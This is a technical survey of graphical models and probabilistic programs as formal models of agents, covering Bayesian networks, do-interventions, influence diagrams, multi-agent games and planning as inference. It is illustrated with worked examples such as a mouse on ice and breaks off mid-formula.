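# Graphical models and probabilistic programs as formal models of agents

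## Belief networks, interventions and probabilistic programs

Graphical models and probabilistic programs both represent a probability distribution over many uncertain quantities. A graphical model is a diagram in which each node is a quantity and arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices as it runs, so repeated runs give a distribution over results. Statisticians and computer scientists developed both to reason from evidence, such as inferring a likely disease from a patient's symptoms. Researchers in AI, cognitive science and philosophy have since adapted them to describe agents, which are systems such as animals, people, firms or robots that choose actions based on their goals.

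Adapting a belief network to model an agent takes some work. A plain network treats the probability that a mouse turns right just like the probability of rain, and no part of it represents what the mouse wants. Formal models of agents differ mostly in what they add to represent this. They share a few concepts, many of which come from the study of causes. That study began with the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who coined the term "Bayesian network" in 1985, developed much of its present form.

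### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, or belief network, has two parts. One is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows such that no route along the arrows leads back to its start. The other is a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, write this factorisation as

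P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of xᵢ.

A belief network for a harbour town might have five yes-or-no variables: low air pressure, a low barometer reading, a storm, engine trouble and a ferry delay. Low pressure makes the barometer read low and makes a storm more likely, and a storm or engine trouble can delay the ferry. A full probability table for these variables needs 31 numbers, but the network needs only ten: one each for pressure and engine trouble, two each for the barometer and the storm, and four for the ferry. In this example, pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. The chance of a storm is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

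Conditioning means keeping only the cases that match an observation and rescaling their probabilities so that they sum to one. The barometer reads low on 34% of days, and on 22.3% of days it reads low and there is a storm. So P(storm | barometer low) is 0.223 / 0.34, or about 0.66.

The graph alone, without any probabilities, shows which observations can bear on which variables. The test, called d-separation, checks every path between two variables, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. An observed variable B blocks a path if it is the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). If B is a collider (A → B ← C), it blocks the path unless B or one of its descendants is observed. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given the observations.

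In the harbour town, the only path between the barometer and the engine is barometer ← pressure → storm → ferry ← engine. The ferry is a collider on this path, so the barometer carries no information about the engine when nothing else is known. Once a passenger learns that the ferry is late, the path opens. A high barometer reading then makes a storm less likely and engine trouble a more likely explanation for the delay. If the passenger also sees whether there is a storm, the path closes again, because the storm is in the middle of a chain.

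An arrow in a Bayesian network need not run from cause to effect. A graph with barometer → pressure can represent the same joint distribution as one with pressure → barometer, given suitable conditional probability tables. A causal Bayesian network adds the assumption that arrows run from cause to effect, which matters for predicting what happens when someone intervenes on a variable.

### Seeing and setting

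Suppose a child opens the barometer and pushes the needle to "low". This doesn't make a storm more likely, but conditioning on the low needle still gives a probability of 0.66, because it treats the needle as a sign of low pressure. Pearl writes the child's action as do(barometer = low). This operation sets the variable from outside, deletes the arrows into it, and leaves every other distribution unchanged. Without the arrow from pressure, P(storm | do(barometer = low)) is 0.31, the same as the probability of a storm without a barometer reading. The whole gap between 0.66 and 0.31 comes from pressure, which is a confounder, a common cause of the barometer reading and the storm.

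A structural causal model puts the same idea into equations. Each variable V has one equation, V = f(parents of V, noise), and independent noise terms supply all the randomness. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x.

Often the suspected cause has some real effect too, and then the analyst has to separate that effect from the confounding. Vonk and colleagues consider a state that threatens retaliation in either explicit or vague terms. Its military capabilities influence how explicit it is, and they also influence whether the adversary attacks. The effect of explicitness itself is

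P(attack | do(explicit)) = Σ_c P(attack | explicit, c) P(c)

with c ranging over strong and weak capabilities. Plain conditioning would put P(c | explicit) where this formula has P(c). If strong states tend to be more explicit, they are over-represented among the explicit cases, and some of the calm that seems to follow from plain speaking is really due to their armies.

That formula only works if someone has measured the confounder. Sometimes the structure of the graph makes it possible to calculate the effect without that measurement. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, rework a well-known example in which an unmeasured genetic trait may influence both smoking and cancer, and smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. Nothing confounds the effect of smoking on tar, so observing that someone smokes and making them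 smoke give the same probabilities for tar. Tar and cancer are confounded, but adjusting for smoking blocks the path through the genetic trait. Combining the two steps gives the effect of smoking on cancer without measuring the trait. This method relies on an assumption about the graph that the data alone cannot confirm.

Pearl arranges such questions in a hierarchy of three layers: which variables are associated, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened had things gone differently. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) states that answering a question requires information from its own layer or a higher one.

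### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a world of three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle one. The mouse makes a choice D to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position X matches the choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets utility U = 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U. The table for U accounts for the cheese's location, which has no node of its own, by giving a mouse on the right a 0.9 probability of success and a mouse on the left a 0.1 probability.

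There are two ways to succeed after choosing right. The mouse can keep its footing and find the cheese where it expected, or slip and be lucky:

- right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

To make this a Bayesian network, D needs a probability table like every other node. If the mouse goes right with probability r, it gets the cheese with probability 0.30 + 0.40r. Once r is fixed, nothing in the network represents a choice, and the same tables would describe a clockwork toy that veers right because one wheel is bent. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the network gives a toy with r = 1 a 30% chance of success. But the network cannot show that a mouse that noticed the change would turn left. Kenton and colleagues therefore start from a model that marks D as a decision and U as a utility, and gives D no equation. Adding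 a decision rule for D turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model.

The mouse example also shows why the third layer of the hierarchy needs equations as well as tables. Suppose the mouse chose right, slipped, and landed on the left. Where would it have landed had it chosen left? One possible equation for X has a single noise term, "slip or no slip", that applies whichever direction the mouse chooses. Under this equation, the mouse would certainly have slipped again and landed on the right. Another equation has an independent noise term for each direction, so the mouse would have landed on the right with probability only 0.25. Both equations imply the same table for X and the same result for every intervention on D, so no number of trials could distinguish them.

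### Expected utility and the softmax policy

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes them:

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | do(a)) U(o)

For the mouse this is 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. Seeing D and setting D give the same values here because no arrow in the graph points into D. A policy gives the probability of each action for each observation the agent might make. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is the single number r, and expected utility is highest at r = 1.

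Real creatures are less consistent. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) makes the difficulty concrete: no assignment of rewards to two bars will lead an expected-utility maximiser to visit the first one 55% of the time, because such an agent goes to the better bar every time. The usual remedy is the softmax policy,

P(a) ∝ exp(β · EU(a))

in which β controls how sharply the agent favours better actions. Only differences in utility matter. With β = 1, a reward about 0.2 higher for the first bar yields the 55%.

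For the mouse, the difference is 0.40, so P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4β)). At β = 0 the mouse picks at random. At β = 1 it goes right with probability 0.60, at β = 5 with probability 0.88, and at β = 20 almost always. The mouse with β = 5 gets the cheese 65% of the time, compared with 70% if it always went right. The value of β means little without the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β.

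The difference between observing the mouse's position and setting it reappears when the network uses the β = 5 policy. An observer who finds the mouse on the left should lower the probability that it chose right from 0.88 to 0.71, since it may have meant to go left. An experimenter who picks the mouse up and puts it down on the left learns nothing about its choice, so should stay at 0.88.

### Decisions over time

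Most decisions come in sequences, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the state Sₜ and the action Aₜ determine the distribution of the next state Sₜ₊₁ and of a reward Rₜ. The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, often with later ones discounted. The graph of an MDP repeats the same pattern at every time step, with arrows from Sₜ and Aₜ to both Sₜ₊₁ and Rₜ. A policy adds an arrow from Sₜ to Aₜ, which makes the graph a Bayesian network unrolled in time. The process is called "Markov" because the current state and action d-separate the next state from the past, blocking every path between them. An agent that can see the current state therefore doesn't need to remember the past.

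In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation Oₜ that depends on the state. Memory helps here because the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen and done. But this history matters only through the probabilities it implies for the current state. These probabilities are the agent's belief state, which it updates by conditioning.

For instance, the cheese's location can have its own node, and the mouse can sniff before it moves, with each sniff independently pointing to the correct side 80% of the time. One sniff that points left lowers the probability of cheese on the right from 0.90 to 0.69. Going right is still better, with a success rate of 0.60 against 0.40. A second sniff that points left lowers the probability to 0.36, and going left is then better, with a success rate of 0.57 against 0.43.

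### Probabilistic programs

Networks become unwieldy when the structure of a situation is itself uncertain: how many objects there are, or how many steps a process takes. Code copes with this more easily. van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, adopt a definition on which a probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two additions, one for drawing random values and one for conditioning on observations. Names vary between languages. Here *sample* draws a value at random, *condition* rejects every run in which a stated test fails, and *infer* takes a program and returns the distribution of its result over the runs that survive. The question about the mouse found on the left looks like this:

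```
mouse():
    choice   = sample(right: 0.88, left: 0.12)
    slipped  = sample(yes: 0.25, no: 0.75)
    position = opposite(choice) if slipped == yes else choice
    condition(position == left)
    return choice

infer(mouse)      # right: 0.71, left: 0.29
```

Guess and check is a crude way to carry out *infer*. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum's *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* defines conditioning this way, as a short function that runs the program, returns the result if it passes the test, and otherwise calls itself to try again. The mouse ends up on the left in about 31% of runs, so each accepted result takes a little over three attempts on average. An observation with a probability of one in a million would take a million. Practical systems use more efficient algorithms, or enumerate the possibilities exactly when there are few enough, but guess and check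 still defines the correct answer.

A program with no recursion and only fixed-length loops compiles to a finite Bayesian network, with one node for each random draw. Recursion breaks this correspondence. For example, a two- or three-line program can flip a coin, stop at heads and call itself again at tails, but no finite graph has a node for every flip it might make. Van de Meent and colleagues explain that inference can still work by running the program, because any run that finishes makes only finitely many draws. However, some programs risk never finishing. One of their examples generates random arithmetic formulas, in which each part splits into two further parts with probability 0.3. If that probability were above one half, some runs would go on forever.

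In exchange, the modeller gets expressive power. Goodman and colleagues show that a very small language with random choice and functions can represent any probability distribution that a computer can compute. Inference in the resulting model may not be feasible, however. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) identifies a class of recursive programs for which the observation limits how far the recursion has to go. In the coin program, if the first heads came on the fourth flip, four calls are enough to compute the probability of that observation exactly. But even with this restriction, exact inference over yes-or-no variables is in general as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

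### Models that call other models

A recursive program corresponds to an infinite graph with a repeating structure. The researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with the factorial function, which returns 1 when n is 0 and otherwise returns n times the factorial of n − 1. If every intermediate quantity is drawn as a node and every dependence as an arrow, each call becomes a box containing the same arrangement of nodes and arrows. The box for n passes n − 1 to the next box and receives the result. Because the boxes are all alike, a few lines of code can describe the whole graph.

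Treating a computation as a causal graph makes interventions on it meaningful. For example, we can ask what the factorial of 5 would be if the factorial of 3 were 11. This question has a definite answer as an intervention on the graph, although it is nonsense as arithmetic. If we set the output of the node that computes the factorial of 3 to 11 and keep all the other operations the same, the result is 5 × 4 × 11 = 220 instead of the usual 120.

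Wentworth also proposes a notation in which do() serves as the function call. The expression do(M, x = 2) means a fresh copy of model M with x set to 2 and all its random variables drawn anew. A model may call another model in this way, or itself:

```
Factorial = Model {
    n       = 4
    smaller = do(Factorial, n = n - 1).result
    result  = 1 if n == 0 else n * smaller
}
```

The language computes a line only when its value is needed, so the chain of calls ends at n = 0. No variable is permanently an input or an output, and a caller may override any of them.

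With this notation, a model of an agent can call a model of the agent's surroundings. For example, a model named Ice can represent the icy squares, with lines for the choice, the position and the success. A second model, Mouse, can then set its choice to the direction a that makes do(Ice, choice = a).success equal 1 most often over many calls. Changing 0.9 to 0.1 inside Ice switches the choice from right to left with no further editing, whereas a fixed table for D would stay the same. The called program may also contain its own *condition* statement. This nested conditioning lets a program represent one agent reasoning about another's reasoning.

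## Adding decisions and utilities to a network with influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision nodes and utility nodes added. Chance nodes, usually drawn as ovals, are ordinary random variables with probability tables. Decision nodes, usually rectangles, stand for choices and have no table. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, turn the values of their parents into a number, and an agent's total utility is the sum over its utility nodes. Arrows into chance and utility nodes show dependence, as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means the agent knows the parent's value when it chooses. If no arrow runs from the weather to the decision whether to carry an umbrella, the person decides without knowing the weather.

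Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, a discipline that helps firms and governments structure hard choices. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, reprinted in 2005, presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can understand. AI researchers were slower to adopt it, which Pearl (2005), in a historical note also titled *Influence Diagrams*, attributes to missing formal foundations, such as an explicit encoding of independence and efficient methods of inference.

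### Filling in the missing table

A decision rule gives the probability of each option for each combination of values the agent might observe. As Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, point out, this is exactly the form of a probability table. Inserting a rule therefore turns a decision node into a chance node. An agent's policy π supplies a rule for each of its decisions, and once every decision has one, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network:

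P^π(all variables) = ∏ P(v | pa_v) × ∏ π(d | pa_d)

The first product runs over the chance and utility nodes, and the second runs over the decisions. The network gives the expected value of every utility node, and solving the diagram means finding the policy that maximizes the sum of these values.

In the mouse's diagram, D → X → U, the policy is a single number r, the probability of going right. Expected utility is 0.30 + 0.40r, which is highest at r = 1, so the solution is to go right every time, with an expected utility of 0.70. If someone moves the cheese so that it is probably on the left, solving the diagram again gives r = 0.

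This also lets forecasters derive probability tables they would otherwise have to guess. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) gives the example of analysts predicting a decision by Iraq. They can draw an influence diagram of the decision as Iraq would see it, solve the diagram, and use the resulting rule as the decision's probability table in their own network. The forecast's accuracy then depends on whether Iraq acts rationally on the beliefs and preferences in the diagram.

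### The value of seeing the cheese

To let the mouse look before it moves, we give the cheese's location its own chance node C, with an arrow to U and an information link to D. The rule now needs one entry for each location, which makes four deterministic rules:

| Rule | Chance of getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.70 |
| Always go left | 0.30 |
| Go towards the cheese | 0.75 |
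| Go away from the cheese | 0.25 |

Going towards the cheese works whenever the mouse doesn't slip. The value of information is the best expected utility with the link minus the best without it, here 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05. The mouse should therefore give up at most 0.05 units of utility for a look.

Knowing whether it will slip on the ice is worth more to this mouse than knowing where the cheese is. If the mouse learned in advance whether it would slip, whichever way it set off, it could choose left if it was going to slip and right otherwise. It would then always end up on the right and get the cheese 90% of the time, which makes the knowledge worth 0.20.

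An observation has value only if it could change the agent's choice. A single sniff that is accurate 80% of the time is worth nothing here, because going right is better whether the sniff points left or right. Two sniffs both point left 10% of the time. In those cases, going left succeeds with probability 0.57 and going right with probability 0.43, so the two sniffs are worth 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014. For an agent on its own, the value of an observation is never negative, since the agent can ignore it. When there are other agents, an agent can be worse off if the others know it has information, because they may change their behavior in response.

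### Several decisions

Now suppose the mouse first decides whether to sniff twice, which lowers its utility by 0.01. The standard method works backwards from the last decision, finding the best direction for everything the mouse might know when it moves (nothing, or one of the four possible results of two sniffs). It then replaces that decision with a table of the best directions, so that only the first decision remains. Sniffing gives an expected utility of 0.714 − 0.01 = 0.704 and not sniffing gives 0.70, so the mouse should sniff.

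Working backwards relies on perfect recall, the assumption that at each decision the agent knows all its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. Koller and Milch prove that under this assumption the best rule for a later decision doesn't depend on the rule for an earlier one. Without it, the best rule for each decision may depend on the rule for the other. For example, a mouse might bury its cheese on the left or the right and forget which by the time it is hungry. Looking on the left is best if it tends to bury the cheese there, and burying on the left is best if it tends to look there. Even if cheese keeps better on the left, a mouse that always buries and looks on the right can't improve by changing only one of its rules.

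Perfect recall increases the computation needed to solve an influence diagram. After n yes-or-no observations there are 2ⁿ possible histories, and the decision rule needs an entry for each, which means about a thousand entries after ten observations and a billion after thirty. Finding each entry also requires inference in a Bayesian network, which can itself be slow.

### Several agents

In Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, each decision and utility node belongs to one agent. In their main example, a tree in Bob's garden blocks Alice's view of the ocean, and Alice decides whether to poison the tree. Bob can't see what she did, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he decides whether to call a tree doctor. Alice then sees whether the doctor came and decides whether to build a patio, which is worth more to her if the tree dies.

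A policy profile contains one policy for each agent, so it fills in every missing table. Alice's best policy now depends on Bob's. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

Finding an equilibrium is much easier if the decisions can be solved one at a time, and whether they can depends on which decisions rely on which others. Koller and Milch say that decision D strategically relies on decision D′ if the agent at D may need to know the rule at D′ to find its own best rule. Their graphical test for this is s-reachability. The test adds a new parent to D′ to represent its decision rule. D′ is s-reachable from D if, given D and everything the agent knows at D, a path is open under d-separation from this new parent to a utility node that belongs to D's owner and lies downstream of D.

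In the tree example, Alice's rule for poisoning could affect Bob's utility only by making the tree sick. Bob observes the sickness, which blocks the path, so he can choose his rule for calling the doctor without knowing hers. Alice's decision to poison does rely on Bob's rule, because the doctor may save the tree. Her decision about the patio also relies on it, because the doctor's visit is evidence about the tree's health only if she knows when Bob would call. In the graph, the visit is an observed collider whose parents are Bob's rule and the tree's sickness. Bob's call must therefore be solved first, then the patio, then the poison.

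The test is exact in the same sense as d-separation. If there is no open path, the other rule never matters, and if there is one, the rule matters for at least some choice of probabilities and utilities. When two decisions rely on each other, as when both agents move at once and each cares what the other does, they must be solved together.

Koller and Milch measured how much computation their algorithm saves on a game about landowners along both sides of a new road. Each owner sees what is built immediately to the north and cares about what the neighbours on every side build. The algorithm has to solve jointly only for the decisions of owners who face each other across the road. A standard method would need a table with more than 10²⁷ entries for four plots and three kinds of building. The new algorithm solved the game for 34 plots in about 80 minutes. It saves no computation in a game where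 every decision relies on every other.

### Interventions before and after agents choose

The arrows between chance nodes in influence diagrams need not be causal. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network under every policy profile. Anyone who intervenes in such a game must also specify whether the agents learn of the intervention in time to change their policies.

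A post-policy intervention happens after the agents have chosen their policies, which they then keep, while a pre-policy intervention happens when they can still adapt. If someone puts the cheese on the left after the mouse has decided to go right, the mouse succeeds only when it slips, which happens 25% of the time. If the mouse learns of the move before deciding, it decides to go left and succeeds 75% of the time.

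Hammond and colleagues represent both kinds of intervention in one graph by giving every variable a mechanism variable as an extra parent. The mechanism variable of a chance node holds its probability table, and that of a decision node holds its decision rule. Arrows between mechanism variables show what each agent takes into account when choosing a rule, so an arrow runs from the cheese's table to the mouse's rule. Post-policy interventions act on the ordinary variables, while pre-policy interventions act on mechanism variables and affect the agents' rules through these arrows. The arrows can form a cycle, since two agents may each respond to the other's rule.

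The worked example is a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker gains 5 by getting a job. Going to university loses a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The only input to its automated hiring system is whether an applicant went to university.

This game has several equilibria. In one kind, nobody goes to university and everybody gets a job. No graduates apply, so the hiring system's rule for them can be anything, including rejecting them all. In another, everybody goes to university and gets a job, for an expected utility of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

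Suppose a government forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know. If everybody went anyway in the original equilibrium, the worker still expects 3.5. If nobody went, the worker may expect as little as −1.5, because they pay for a degree and are then certain to be rejected. But if the firm knows about the policy before it sets its hiring rule, the worker expects 3.5 regardless of the original equilibrium. The firm can't infer temperament from compulsory attendance, and hiring a random worker is worth 0.5 to it on average, against −0.5 for rejecting one, so it hires everyone. Because a game can have many equilibria, Hammond and colleagues answer such questions with a set of values, one for each equilibrium.

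Observing that the worker went to university rules out the equilibria in which nobody goes, and the possible expected utilities are then 3.5 and 4. The 4 comes from a third kind of equilibrium, in which only hard workers ever go.

Often only some agents know about an intervention. For instance, workers may hear of a new scholarship before employers do. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) let each agent respond only to the interventions it can see. They prove that any intervention can be built from four operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one. Applications have lagged behind this theory. Vonk and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers avoided causal and game-theoretic models because they found them hard to understand and implement.

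### Agents with mistaken models of one another

In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2014) let agents start from different prior beliefs. Standard game theory usually assumes that agents share a prior, so they can disagree only if they have observed different things. Each node of Gal and Pfeffer's network is a block, a whole multi-agent influence diagram that represents either reality or an agent's model of it. Inside a block, a special chance node gives the probability that one agent assigns to a given decision coming from each of the available blocks.

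In one example, Alice and Bob manage opposing baseball teams. Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether his team should throw a pitch that guards against it. Bob believes that the runner is slow, but thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice believes the runner is fast. The network represents this possible belief of Alice's with a second block, which copies the first except that the runner is fast. In the second block's solution, Alice always steals, so Bob expects a steal with a probability of at least 80%. But Alice knows that the runner is slow, and she doesn't steal. The network can thus represent Bob's mistaken model of Alice without treating either manager as irrational.

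An agent can also be uncertain about its own future choices. Gal and Pfeffer distinguish the best response, which is what an agent should do given its beliefs, from the actually played strategy, which is what the model predicts it will do. Suppose the mouse knows that half the time it will panic and bolt in a direction it would have chosen without sniffing. Two sniffs then help only when it stays calm, so their value falls from 0.014 to 0.007. If sniffing twice also lowers its utility by 0.01, the mouse should now skip the sniffs because it might panic later.

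Gal and Pfeffer tested their approach on repeated rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a simple pattern-finder predicts that Alice will play rock. If Bob thinks she will follow the pattern, he plays paper. If Alice expects that, she plays scissors, and if Bob expects that, he plays rock. Their program kept a probability for each depth of reasoning the opponent might be using, updated these probabilities as it played, and chose the best response to the mixture. It beat each of the top ten programs from an earlier competition in 3,000-round matches. However, Gal and Pfeffer had modified these opponents, stopping the winning program from playing at random when it was behind and limiting every opponent's memory to 100 rounds. Their own program used only the last four rounds.

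Any network of this kind can be converted into a single large multi-agent influence diagram, so it adds no expressive power. However, it records which parts describe the world and which describe an agent's beliefs about the world, and this distinction is hard to recover from the large diagram.

### Labels that come from outside

All these methods require someone to first mark certain nodes as decisions and assign each one an owner. The solution procedure doesn't check these labels. A modeller could draw the clockwork toy's turn as a decision and give the toy a utility for cheese, and the solution would be to go right, which is what the toy does. The mistake would show only if someone moved the cheese and the toy still went right.

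It can be just as unclear whose decision a node represents. In the job market game, the hiring decision belongs to the firm, although software makes it. If the software's supplier had tuned it to another target, such as filling vacancies quickly, a diagram with the firm's utilities would predict the wrong hiring rule. An influence diagram can also be seen as an ordinary Bayesian network in which certain probability tables must be optimal for some agent. The modeller still has to specify which tables and which agent, unless there is a way to test for decisions by intervening on the system.

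## Planning by conditioning on success

Solving an influence diagram requires inference, to compute the probability of each outcome under a policy, and maximisation, to pick the best policy. Planning as inference aims to choose actions using inference alone. The modeller gives the agent's action a probability table (the prior) and adds the goal to the network as an event. Conditioning on that event gives new probabilities for the actions (the posterior), which serve as the policy. This is useful in practice because any algorithm for inference in Bayesian networks or probabilistic programs can also be used for planning.

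Suppose the mouse on ice is equally likely to go either way before anyone considers the cheese. Going right succeeds with probability 0.70 and going left with probability 0.30, so

P(right | success) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.70

The posterior gives the better direction a higher probability, but a mouse that samples its direction from the posterior gets the cheese only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a mouse that always goes right. Researchers have found several ways to close this gap.

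### Optimality variables

Most goals aren't all-or-nothing, and rewards may arrive at many time steps. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, deals with this by adding a yes-or-no node Oₜ, the optimality variable, to each step of a Markov decision process. Its parents are the state and the action, and its table is

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

where r is the reward. Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but a modeller can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them without changing which plan is best. Oₜ doesn't stand for anything an agent could observe. It is a device for turning rewards into probabilities, and it uses the exponential because multiplying exponentials adds up the rewards.

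A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. Conditioning on Oₜ = 1 at every step gives

P(trajectory | all Oₜ = 1) ∝ P(s₁) ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ))

with a uniform prior over actions. The first part is how readily the environment produces the trajectory, and the second part depends on the trajectory's total reward. If the environment is deterministic, the first part is the same for every possible trajectory, so the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest reward. Finding it is ordinary planning.

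### Backward messages and soft values

An agent that may need to react to events wants a policy rather than a single trajectory. Levine computes one with backward messages. The message mₜ(s, a) is the probability that every optimality variable from step t onwards equals 1, given state s and action a. At the last step it is exp(r(s, a)). Two operations then carry it back in time:

- average over actions: mₜ(s) = Σ_a P(a) mₜ(s, a)
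- average over next states: mₜ₋₁(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) mₜ(s′)

With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of each action in state s is proportional to mₜ(s, a).

For example, a mouse on a dry floor chooses between two rooms and then between two bowls. In the left room, one bowl holds cheese worth 1 and the other is empty. In the right room, both bowls hold cheese worth 0.8. After subtracting 1 from each reward, the messages for the four bowls are 1, 0.37, 0.82 and 0.82. The average is 0.68 for the left room and 0.82 for the right, so the mouse goes right with probability 0.54. The best single plan is to go to the full bowl on the left, which has a posterior probability of 0.33, against 0.27 for each bowl on the right. The right room is more probable overall because it offers two good plans. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the mouse would go left with probability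 0.79.

Taking logarithms makes the link to standard planning methods visible. With Q = log m(s, a) and V = log m(s), and leaving out a constant from the uniform prior, the two operations become

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

for a deterministic environment in which action a leads to s′. These are soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equation has max_a Q(s, a) in place of the first right-hand side, and the two nearly agree when one action is much better than the rest.

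Levine shows that in a deterministic environment the posterior policy exactly maximises the expected sum of rewards plus the policy's entropy at each step. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how spread out a distribution is and equals zero when one action is certain. Maximising this objective is called maximum entropy control, or maximum entropy reinforcement learning when the agent learns from experience. Dividing every reward by a temperature α weights the entropy by α, and as α approaches zero the posterior policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy.

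### Luck in the posterior

When chance affects what happens after an action, the second equation changes to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

whereas an agent that maximises expected reward needs the plain average E[V(s′)]. The mouse on ice shows one consequence. If outcomes get the weight exp(βU), where U is 1 for cheese and 0 otherwise, then

P(right) = (0.70 exp(β) + 0.30) / (exp(β) + 1)

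This is 0.59 at β = 1 and 0.697 at β = 5, and it stays below 0.70 for any β. The softmax policy gives 0.60 and 0.88 at the same values and tends to 1 as β grows. A larger β gives successes more weight relative to failures, but 30% of the successes still come from going left.

The posterior also changes the probabilities of events that the mouse doesn't control. On the real floor, the mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.75. Lucky slips account for only 0.025 of the 0.70 probability of success after going right, so given that the mouse went right and succeeded, the probability that it kept its footing is 0.675 / 0.70 ≈ 0.96.

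This distortion can make the worse option look better. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 2 or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is only 1. But the sure reward gets a weight of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the gamble gets 0.2 × exp(5) + 0.8, or about 30.5. The posterior probability of choosing the gamble is therefore 0.80, and the posterior probability of winning, given that the agent gambles, is 0.97. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can partly control the environment, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

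*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) identifies what the posterior policy optimises in such cases. It studies a family of problems in which a parameter η sets the agent's attitude to risk. For small η, the agent minimises roughly its average cost plus η/2 times the variance of that cost, where the cost includes a penalty for acting too predictably. The agent avoids risk when η is positive and seeks it when η is negative. Maximum entropy control is the case η = 0, and the exact posterior is the limit as η falls to −1. In the example above, the probability of gambling is 0.80 at η = −1, 0.27 at η = 0 and 0.14 at η = 1. The paper also proves that in a deterministic environment the optimal policy is the same for every η, so the problem can't show up in the example of the mouse on the dry floor.

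### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy uses variational inference, which approximates a posterior p by searching a chosen family for the distribution q closest to it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Levine requires q to use the true distribution of starting states and the true transition probabilities, so that only the policy can vary. The terms for the dynamics then cancel, and minimising the divergence means maximising expected reward plus entropy, now in an environment with chance. The second Bellman equation becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], as it should.

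For a single decision, the corrected version gives the softmax policy, so the agent offered the gamble takes it with probability 0.27. The corrected version averages the reward over outcomes and then exponentiates, while the exact posterior exponentiates the reward of each outcome and then averages. Exponentiating first never gives a smaller value, and it gives a larger one whenever an action's reward is uncertain, which is why the exact posterior is optimistic.

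The correction needs finite rewards. If the modeller conditions directly on getting the cheese, every trajectory that fails has posterior probability zero. On ice, every policy sometimes fails, so every policy is infinitely far from the posterior and the method can't rank them. Weighting trajectories by exp(βU) instead avoids this because failed trajectories keep some probability.

### Planning as its own type of inference

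Levine's method still rewards the agent for acting randomly. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) find that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different computations. Marginal inference sums over all trajectories, as the backward messages do. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over what the environment does. Each maximises the same first term plus a different entropy term.

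For the mouse, marginal inference chooses the probability r of going right that maximises

r log 0.70 + (1 − r) log 0.30 + H(r)

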